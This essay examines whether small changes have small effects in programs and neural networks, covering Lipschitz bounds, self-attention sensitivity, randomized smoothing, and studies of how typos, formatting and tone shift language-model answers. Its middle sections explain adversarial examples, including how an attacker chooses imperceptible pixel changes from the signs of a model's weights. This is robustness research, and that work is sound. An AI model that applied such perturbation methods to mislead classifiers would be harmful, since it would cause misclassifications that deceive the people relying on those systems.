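Reed and Pierce developed it for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. The publisher adds random noise to each answer, and the amount depends on how much one person's record could change that answer. Adding one person to a count changes it by at most 1, so a little noise is enough. This maximum change is the Lipschitz constant, and underestimating it could expose someone's data.

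### Kinds of edit instead of sizes

None of these results covers changes to a program's own text. For those changes, the number of altered characters is a poor guide to how much the program's behaviour will change. Renaming a variable may alter a thousand lines without changing the behaviour at all. Replacing "<" with ">" can reverse a decision, though it alters only one character.

Kincaid and Zhu (2026), in *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis*, classify edits by kind. They study program analysis, in which one program examines another and reports facts about it, such as the range of values a variable can take. Users expect these reports to change predictably when they edit their code, but the reports often don't. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a loop counts from 1 to 5, and a common method of analysis correctly finds that the counter stays between 1 and 5. If the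 programmer adds a second variable that keeps a running total, the same method finds only the upper limit, although the counter behaves as before.

Kincaid and Zhu use category theory, which describes mathematical objects by the relationships between them. They call an analysis robust for a relationship if, whenever two programs have that relationship, their analysis results have it too. For example, if one program is a renamed copy of another, the results should be the same except for the names. They show how to build analyses that are robust for renaming and for some changes to loop structure. They note that, by Rice's theorem, no analysis can give equivalent results for all equivalent programs.

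The guarantee covers what a tool reports about a program, not the program's behavior. It also applies only to edits that keep the two programs closely related, whereas programmers usually edit a program to change its behavior. The kind of edit may be a better guide to its effect than any distance between the programs. For example, a programmer who knows that an edit only renames a variable can predict its effect without measuring the edit's size.

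### Coarse continuity

In the debate that Denning published, Scherlis agreed that software is discontinuous in principle. But he objected that designers of large systems deliberately try to make small investments yield small improvements, so that neither customers nor developers have to take big risks. He thought many clever designs had come close to this "coarse continuity", and gave the operating system UNIX and the text editor GNU Emacs as examples.

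Scherlis measured changes and effects differently from Dijkstra. For him, a small change in what users want should take only a little work to provide. A system can have this property even if a single wrong character would crash it. He also cautioned that apparent continuity at one level may depend on a drastic redesign of some component below it, which weakens the case somewhat because the work was then not small for the people who did the redesign.

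Programmers usually pursue coarse continuity through modular design. They divide a system into parts and agree on an interface for each, a description of what the part accepts and returns. On UNIX, for example, a user can pass the output of one small program to another. If someone replaces the sorting program with a faster one that gives the same output, the other programs don't need to change.

Modules limit where the effect of a change can spread, but only if the interface covers everything the other parts rely on. Cloudflare's program relied on getting each column only once, and Ariane 5's guidance software relied on horizontal velocity staying within a limit, but no interface guaranteed either. Modules also can't keep an effect small if everything passes through one of them, as every request to Google's cloud passed through Service Control.

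Scherlis gave no measurements, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether modular systems have this property. The nearest evidence is Purushothaman and Perry's study of a telephone switch, where very large changes were faulty far more often than one-line changes. The study links the size of a change to how often it is faulty, but it does not show that the damage from a faulty line is limited. It also does not show that modular design explains the link, since larger changes offer more places for mistakes.

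### Which part of Dijkstra's claim survives

Dijkstra's claim is too strong as a statement about all of computing. The ordinary difference between numbers is a meaningful metric, and under it small changes to the input have small effects on the results of sorting, shortest distances (which Dijkstra's own algorithm computes) and many other computations. Small changes can have large effects when a program chooses between options that differ in a way that matters to the user, and the same is true of choices people make without computers.

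Whether a change to a program's state counts as small depends on the metric. Flipping the most significant bit of a stored number is a small change when measured in bits but a large one when measured by the number's value. If the rest of the program has a modest Lipschitz constant, the size of the effect will match the change in value. Measuring by value classes the flip as a large change but does not make it less harmful, and a hardware fault can cause it as easily as it can cause a small change.

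The claim is strongest for changes to program text, and Dijkstra's 1992 argument also applies to them. Suppose a program prints a ten-digit number written in its code. Ten one-character edits can turn 0000000000 into 9999999999, which changes the output by almost ten billion. By the triangle inequality, at least one of those edits must change it by almost a billion. The same will happen in any language that lets people write very different programs in a few characters, and a language without that property would be of little use.

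Avoiding this requires a measure that takes account of what the text means. That is simple for the digits of a number, where an edit to the first digit counts for more. For programs in general, it means returning to the behavioural distance, and Rice's theorem rules out any method that always computes that distance exactly. A tool may still prove that a particular edit changes nothing, or that another can't move the output by more than some amount, as long as it is allowed to give no answer for other edits.

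## Are neural networks continuous?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which training adjusts. Nearly every step in a network is a continuous function, so small enough changes have small effects. But a network can still be so steep that a tiny change has a large effect, and many networks end by choosing one option from a list, which is a discontinuous step.

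### Why training needs gradual change

A network consists of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, called the activation, to each sum. ReLU, a very common activation, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. All these steps are continuous, and so is any chain of them.

Training depends on small changes to a network's weights having small effects on its outputs. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong those outputs are. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight $w$ and should output 10 for an input of 2. With $w=3$, the output is 6, and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope at that point is −16, so raising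 $w$ by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 1.6. It actually falls by 1.56.

Now suppose the network returns 1 if the product is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, and the right answer is 1. Both $w=3$ and $w=3.1$ give 0, so the loss doesn't change. The slope is 0 everywhere except at $w=5$, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. A slope of 0 gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the weight. For the same reason, engineers don't train a classifier directly on its number of right answers, which changes only in whole steps. They use a loss that also falls when the score of the right answer rises slightly.

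An occasional kink does little harm. ReLU has a slope everywhere except at exactly 0, where training software uses a fixed value instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that designers choose nearly linear parts because they make networks easier to train.

Weights therefore have a usable metric that program text lacks. It is the ordinary distance between two settings of the weights, and there is always a setting halfway between them, whereas no program is halfway between one that uses "<" and one that uses ">". Every successful training run is evidence that this metric is useful, because the slope of the loss predicted the effects of many small steps well enough to lower the loss. This counts against reading Dijkstra as claiming that such a metric is impossible, at least for changes to weight values. But the loss is an average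 over many examples, so a step that lowers it slightly may still change the model's answer to one of them.

### How steep a network can be

The limits on successive steps multiply, as they do in Reed and Pierce's type system. If each of ten layers can magnify a change by at most 3, the whole network can magnify it by at most $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound, and networks usually stay well below it. Suppose one layer turns the pair $(a,b)$ into $(3a,\,b/3)$ and the next turns $(a,b)$ into $(a/3,\,3b)$. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together the two layers return the original pair, so their true constant is 1. A network reaches the bound only if the changes that each layer magnifies most are also the ones the next layer magnifies most. ReLU can also remove a change completely by setting the numbers that carry it to 0.

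The bound is also very sensitive to the figures used to calculate it. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an older activation, a constant of 1, when its exact constant is 1/4. If our ten layers use the sigmoid, this correction lowers the bound from 59,049 to about 0.06. Many modern networks add each layer's input to its output, which raises a layer's bound from 3 to 4 and the bound for ten layers to more than a million. Calculating the network's exact constant instead is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast for large networks, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

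Transformers, the networks behind most language models, don't even have a finite bound that covers all inputs. They rely on a step called self-attention. Each position in a text has its own list of numbers, and self-attention replaces it with a weighted average of the lists at all positions. It computes the weights by multiplying pairs of lists and passing the results through softmax, a function that turns any scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that the standard form of this step has no global Lipschitz constant.

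In the simplest case, each position holds one number, and the share of $x_j$ in the average for position $i$ is proportional to $e^{x_i x_j}$. If the three positions hold 0, 30 and −30, all the products for the first position are 0, so each number gets a share of one third and the average is 0. If the first number rises to 0.01, the share of 30 grows to 44 per cent and that of −30 shrinks to 24 per cent. The average rises to about 5.9, nearly 600 times the change in the input. In general, the slope at 0 is the variance of the numbers (a measure of how spread out they are) plus $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of positions. With 300 and −300 in place of 30 and −30, the slope is about 60,000. The numbers can be spread out without limit, so no constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

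Self-attention is still continuous, and it has a Lipschitz constant if the size of its inputs is limited. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this condition matters little in practice, because there are finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded. Researchers have also worked out local bounds, which hold only near a given input. Luo and colleagues describe one from 2024 that contains the factor $n(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of positions. A common type of image model divides a picture into 196 patches, which makes that factor 38,612. Another bound from the same year grows only as the square root of $n$, which is 14 here.

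*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on attention's sensitivity that depends on how the shares are distributed. With two positions that have shares $p$ and $1-p$, the relevant term is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 when the shares are equal and about 0.02 when one of them is 99 per cent. Attention is therefore less sensitive when nearly all the weight falls on one position. For a large image model tested on 5,000 images, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones. But it covers only one attention step, and multiplying such bounds across many layers may again give a figure that is far too high.

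### Many tiny changes in the same direction

Even a model with a modest constant can be easy to mislead if it has many inputs. Suppose a model computes a single score, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, from a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants to raise the score adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative one. Each product then rises by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the score rises by

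$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If the weights have an average size of 0.01, their sizes add up to about 1,505. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. Changing every input by that amount shifts the score by 1,505/255, or about 5.9. Nobody would notice the difference in the picture, but the model's answer would change for any image whose score was less than 5.9 below the threshold.

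Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.015, which is 388 times less than if every change moved the score in the same direction. A model can therefore handle random camera noise well and still fail when someone chooses the changes. Danglot and colleagues' countdown program had a similar gap between average and worst-case behaviour, but here an attacker can find the worst case from the signs of the weights, without searching.

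Whether the attacker's change is small depends on the metric. If distance means the largest change to any one input, the change is 1/255 and the Lipschitz constant is 1,505. If distance means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, then 150,528 changes of 1/255 give a total distance of 1.52. With all weights of size 0.01, the Lipschitz constant for this distance is 3.9. Multiplying the distance by the constant gives a shift of 5.9 under both metrics.

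Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this as the main explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that networks behave almost linearly because designers want them to be easy to train, so what misleads a weighted sum should also mislead a network. Their attack works out the slope of the loss for each input and moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They first tried it on a model that used one weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They used a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent, but people can still read the altered digits easily.

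A small neural network trained to recognise all ten digits got 89.4 per cent of the altered images wrong. When Goodfellow and colleagues also trained it on altered images, a method now known as adversarial training, its error rate fell to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. The error rate was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. This fits the arithmetic, since random noise almost never resembles the worst-case alteration.

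### Rival explanations

The arithmetic is correct for a single weighted sum, though the shift grows with the number of inputs only if the weights don't shrink to compensate. It is less certain that this arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, but its slope changes from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that moving in the direction of the attack crossed more regions than moving in a random direction. The paper takes this to refute the linear explanation's main assumption. The attack evidently works anyway, perhaps because the slopes in neighbouring regions are similar enough.

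Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from "non-robust features" in images, faint patterns that help to predict the right category but that a tiny change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the wrong category. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so it must have learned something about real cats from the changes.

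This result is hard to explain if all adversarial changes are meaningless noise, though some may be. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another explanation. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. The overlap normally does little harm because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up on one target. In small models that stored 100 features in 20 numbers, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition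 only indirectly in a real image network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but is not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. The proposed explanations are compatible with one another. For example, superposition could create the overlaps through which many small changes add up. The explanations also affect what counts as a discontinuity. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, many adversarial changes look small to people but greatly alter the patterns that distinguish one category from another.

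### How robust image models are now

Ordinary training still gives very little protection against small, deliberate changes to the input. Yudin and colleagues tested an undefended image transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Its accuracy fell from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 2/255.

Adversarial training protects models much better, but it makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from a public leaderboard with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the best undefended model classified 99.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The most robust defended model classified 93.6 per cent correctly, and 75.28 per cent when attackers could change each value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger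 pictures and 1,000 categories, the 30 defended models averaged 73 per cent on ordinary pictures and 47 per cent under attack, even though the attackers could make changes only half as large.

The newest of these defended models date from 2024, so later ones may do better. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack might find failures that the standard ones miss. After more than a decade of research, changes that people can barely see still make the best of these CIFAR-10 models misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

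### From scores to words

A language model's input and output are both discrete. The system splits a user's text into tokens, and there is no token halfway between "safe" and "unsafe". Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers. The network could process a list halfway between the ones for "safe" and "unsafe", but no user can type it. The smallest change a user can make is one token, so continuity guarantees little, as with whole numbers.

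At its output, the network gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Under greedy decoding, the system picks the token with the highest logit. If the two leading tokens have logits of 2.000 and 1.999, raising the second by 0.002 puts it ahead, and the system outputs a different token. If these were the only two tokens, the first one's probability, which softmax computes from the logits, would drop only from 50.025 to 49.975 per cent. As with the two roads of nearly equal length, the choice changes abruptly even though the scores change gradually. The choice stays the same when the leading logit is ahead by more than twice the largest shift in any logit.

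Many systems instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A slight shift in the logits then changes only slightly how often each token appears. But two runs can still give different answers, even with the same random numbers, because a draw may fall so close to the border between two tokens that the shift changes which one is chosen.

A swapped token also affects everything after it, because the system adds each token to the text and the network uses the whole text to score the next one. Suppose some slight disturbance, such as a difference in rounding, has a 0.1 per cent chance of swapping each token, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ tokens changes is

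$$1-0.999^{\,n}.$$

The chance that an answer diverges is about 10 per cent for 100 tokens, 50 per cent for 693 and 86 per cent for 2,000. A disturbance that rarely changes a one-word answer can therefore make most long answers diverge.

This calculation assumes that swaps are independent, which is a simplification. Swaps happen where two tokens are nearly tied, and some texts have many more near-ties than others. If most of the risk were concentrated in a few texts, fewer answers would diverge than the formula predicts for the same average rate. Answers can also diverge in wording without diverging in meaning. The model may make the same points in slightly different words after "big" replaces "large", but if "no" replaces "yes" at the start, it may go on to give reasons for the opposite conclusion.

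### Using noise to get a guarantee

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter a classifier's answer, even if the underlying network is very steep. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

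Let $p_A$ be the probability that the original classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the most common answer stays the same for any change to the image with a straight-line length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point with a share $p$ of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for $p=0.5$, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)$, or about 0.64.

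The proof works because the noise blurs any sharp boundary. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud, and a small change to the image moves the cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The share of copies in each category can therefore change only gradually. In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower the leading category's share from 90 per cent to 61 per cent at worst, and lowering it to half takes a change of at least 0.64.

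The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which could be as erratic as a hash function. If we apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to a category's smoothed share, the result has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, meaning it changes at most $1/\sigma$ times as much as the image does. The smoothed classifier still has boundaries where its answer jumps, but each image is at least the radius away from the nearest one.

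The guarantee covers only small changes to large images. A change of length 0.64 can alter 100 colour values by 16/255 each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it alters each by only about 0.4/255, less than the smallest step an image file can store. The earlier attack changed every value by 1/255, which gives a length of 1.52, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much such guarantees reduce accuracy on ImageNet. For each radius, they report the share of test images that the smoothed classifier got right with a guarantee of at least that radius.

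| Radius | Right, with a guarantee | Right on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The method is slow because it estimates the probabilities by classifying many noisy copies. These estimates can be off, so a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that improved the radii by adding adversarial training, and other work that proved limits on what smoothing can achieve.

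### Distance and meaning

A guarantee about pixels is useful only to the extent that the pixel distance between images reflects what people care about, and often it doesn't. Moving a picture of one-pixel-wide vertical black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The new picture is at a distance of 388 from the original, the largest possible for an image of this size, but it still shows the same stripes. On a photograph of a road sign, changing 100 pixels might be enough to turn a speed limit of 30 into 80. Even if all 100 change from black to white, the distance is only about 17.

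A classifier with a guaranteed radius of 20 around the photograph would therefore have to give both signs the same answer, and it would still have no guarantee for the shifted stripes. Human judgement may not settle which changes are meaningful either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed what labels a computer had given to adversarial images. People did better than chance on most of the images, so at least some of them contain patterns that people can recognise too.

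Text has the same problem, and here too much continuity can also be a fault. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between two prompts of equal length by the fraction of tokens that differ. They studied transformers in which each position uses only earlier positions, as in most chatbots, and the numbers that mark a token's position stay within fixed limits. They proved that for any such model and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a positive fraction $\delta$ such that changing at most that fraction of the tokens, but not the last one, changes no next-token probability by more than $\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is.

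In a long enough prompt, one token is a tiny fraction of the whole, so the model's next token can hardly depend on it, even when it should. Pasten and colleagues gave several models 100 pairs of prompts that asked whether a short program contained a syntax error. The prompts in each pair differed by one token, which made one program correct and the other faulty. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 changed its answer for only 21 per cent of the pairs, and phi-4 never did.

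The theorem may not be the reason for these failures. It doesn't give the size of $\delta$, and if $\delta$ is below a thousandth, the theorem doesn't apply to a one-token change in a 1,000-token prompt. The models were also small by current standards, and within one family the larger ones detected the change more often. The proof also doesn't cover models that write out a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the prompt. But the task shows that a useful language model can't treat every one-token change as small. It has to ignore a doubled space but react to a missing bracket, even though each can be a one-token change.

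## How much do small prompt changes alter a language model's answers?

A useful language model has to ignore some small changes to its prompt (the text it receives) and react to others. Measuring a model's sensitivity therefore requires both counting how many answers change after small edits and knowing which ones should change.

### Small edits and small changes of meaning

The edit distance between two sentences is the smallest number of words you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Adding "not" after "may" in "You may take this with milk" reverses the advice, but the edit distance is only 1. "Drinking milk with it is fine" gives the same advice as the original, but the distance is 6 because you have to replace every word. A model whose answers changed in proportion to edit distance would get both cases wrong.

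Like Hamming distance, edit distance is a proper metric, but it compares the wording of prompts, not their meaning. Researchers who test prompts therefore ask people or another language model whether an edited prompt still has the same correct answer.

To measure the effect of rewording a prompt, researchers also need to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same, since many systems choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model's answer changes 12 per cent of the time after a rewording and 4 per cent of the time when someone repeats the original prompt. The rewording then accounts for only about 8 percentage points. Researchers can't make this subtraction if they run each prompt only once.

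*MAWILE* (2026), a set of tests for language models that grade other models' answers, separates the effect of prompt changes from chance variation. On one collection of questions, the small model Gemma 3 4B reversed 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of its verdicts when it graded the same item again, but 13.8 to 16.0 per cent after edits that preserved the meaning, so chance variation can explain very little of the difference. On another collection, Gemma changed its verdict after harmless edits less often than two other models but was the least accurate of the three, so stability alone does not show that a model grades well.

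### Formatting and the scoring of answers

The best-known measurement comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took few-shot prompts, which contain a few worked examples, and changed only the formatting, such as capitalization, spacing and separators. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy was up to 76 percentage points higher with the best format than with the worst. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to formatting, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

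Wording had large effects too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt and 54.86 per cent with its best. Both gaps are extreme cases from models that are now several generations old.

The scoring may have caused some of the differences. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that it causes much of the reported sensitivity. In multiple-choice tests, the scoring program often compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, such as A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, regardless of what the model writes. But one of Hua and colleagues' prompts asked for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B". A model that is about to write "I" may give every letter a tiny probability, and the order of those probabilities may mean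 little. Tests with free-form answers have a similar problem. If the expected answer is "50 years" and the scoring program counts matching words, "Fifty years" gets only half marks.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where the usual scoring method was available, they compared it with a second one, in which they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

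On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged across prompt templates from 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options, to 90 per cent. Under the second method, its accuracy averaged about 90 per cent, with a standard deviation across templates of half a percentage point. The second method also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising its average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

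Two checks count against the explanation that the Gemini judge was too generous. On a mathematics benchmark where the usual program already recognises equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable under both methods. Three students also marked 600 answers from each benchmark by hand and agreed closely with the judge overall, though less so on questions about stories. The scoring problem also affects older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the new method cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Hua and colleagues did not repeat the experiment that produced the 76-point gap, so it is unknown how much of that gap came from scoring.

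Some sensitivity remained even when people did the marking. The students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answer was either right every time or wrong every time. The share was 88 per cent on short factual questions but only 52 per cent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The ranking of the open models also remained unstable on GPQA, with a correlation of 0.50 under the better scoring.

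So for about a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Total accuracy can still stay almost constant, because a template that makes some right answers wrong also makes some wrong answers right. That stability is useful to a company comparing models by their average scores, but not to a person asking a single question. Any one rewording may still affect few answers, because 12 templates provide many chances for a change. If each template independently had a 2.6 per cent chance of reversing whether an answer was right, about 27 per cent of questions would have at least one reversal.

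A prompt can also specify the answer's format, such as a structured data file. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) that such requirements make open models reason less accurately, while most closed models lose little or no accuracy.

### Typing errors and stray characters

Typing errors damage a prompt in a way that rewording does not. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of change on the same models, altering the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the correct answer. To check this, they had a language model examine samples of every kind of edit and three experts examine the riskiest kinds. The edited question kept all the crucial information in 99.8 per cent of the cases.

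The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks. "Damaged words" includes typing errors and words split or run together. "Padding" means stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. "Additions" means extra text, such as an emotional phrase.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Additions | Rewording |
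|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Rewording lowered most models' scores by less than a point, which agrees with Hua and colleagues' findings. Damaging words lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points, even though a few typing errors usually change far less of the text than a rewording does. The rewording result should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardised language may have made some questions easier.

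The losses come from a single run of each prompt, so they include some run-to-run variation. Picking the lowest of several scores also makes chance variation look like a loss. Chance variation matters little for a 20-point drop but could account for a good part of a one-point drop.

Romanou and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompts. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, and $\bar p$ the average over all questions. The total variance in correctness then has two parts:

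$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The variance of the $p_i$ reflects some questions being harder than others. The last term, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, reflects questions that the model answers correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten versions and another in five of ten. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from differences in difficulty and 0.125, or two-thirds, comes from changes in the prompt.

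Prompts accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures measure the prompts' share of the variance, not the share of answers that changed. A model that answered every question correctly in 99 of 100 versions of the prompt would get only 1 per cent of its answers wrong, but all of its variance would come from the prompts.

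Typing errors can affect language models strongly because they change how words are split into tokens. A model may receive "problem" as one token but "porblem" as several unfamiliar fragments, so swapping two letters can change the model's input for the whole word. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, compared such errors with fillers such as "um" and "you know". For the typing errors, they altered one character in 10 per cent of the words. Adding fillers lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems from 84.5 to 84.0 per cent, while replacing letters with neighbouring keys lowered it to 70.6 per cent and swapping adjacent letters lowered it to 56.9 per cent.

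Although each answer was either right or wrong, the proportion of right answers fell gradually as the number of errors in the prompts increased. Across four open models and four benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 74 per cent on clean prompts to below 40 per cent when 30 per cent of the words contained errors.

It is clearer that typing errors reduce accuracy than how much they reduce it. Zhu and colleagues report three experiments that used Llama 3.1 8B, the same mathematics benchmark and the same rate of neighbouring-key errors. Accuracy fell by 18 points in the experiment with 1,000 questions, by 5 in the one with 500 and by 38 in the one with 100. Damaged numbers also caused most of the failures in mathematics. If an edit turned 15 into 51, it changed the problem, and the model would have been right to give a different answer.

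### An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem leaves the original words intact but gives the model information it doesn't need. For example, a problem about how many apples a girl has left might also mention her brother's age. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) took 248 school problems in nine languages and made versions with new names, new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence. They tested five examples of each version.

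Adding the sentence and changing the names lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points (Gemini 3.0 Pro) to 4.7 points (DeepSeek V3). Changing the numbers often lowered accuracy more. GPT-4.1 fell from 79.5 to 65.9 per cent when only the numbers changed. But the numbers are relevant to the answer, so this drop doesn't show sensitivity to irrelevant changes. The new sums may have been harder, or the model may have seen the original problems in training.

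Comparing only versions with new numbers gives a cleaner estimate of the sentence's effect. Here are the average accuracies for some of the models.

| Model | New numbers | New numbers and irrelevant sentence | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 86.2% | 85.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 75.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 63.5% | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.6% | 52.1% | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.5% | 70.5% | 4.0 |
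| Gemma 3 27B | 59.2% | 54.7% | 4.5 |

These losses are small on average, but a sentence that distracts a model on one problem may do nothing on the next. Models from the same company can also differ in how much prompt changes affect them. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that in tests of causal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same results across eight conditions that varied content and prompting style. The results of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly varied, but less so when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

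### Typing, spacing and tone in medical messages

When a model gives medical advice, a changed answer could affect someone's treatment. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way a patient writes affects the advice a model gives. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They altered each message in nine ways and gave each version at least three times to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

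The researchers then recorded whether each model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician or receive further clinical resources. The table shows how much more often these recommendations changed when the message was altered, in percentage points averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
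| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful, dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Some of these changes in advice increased care, but on balance they reduced it. On the question of managing at home, the dramatic tone raised the rate of reduced care by 6.5 points and extra spaces raised it by 3.6. Typing errors raised it by only 1.0, which Gourabathina and colleagues did not find statistically significant. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients than for male ones.

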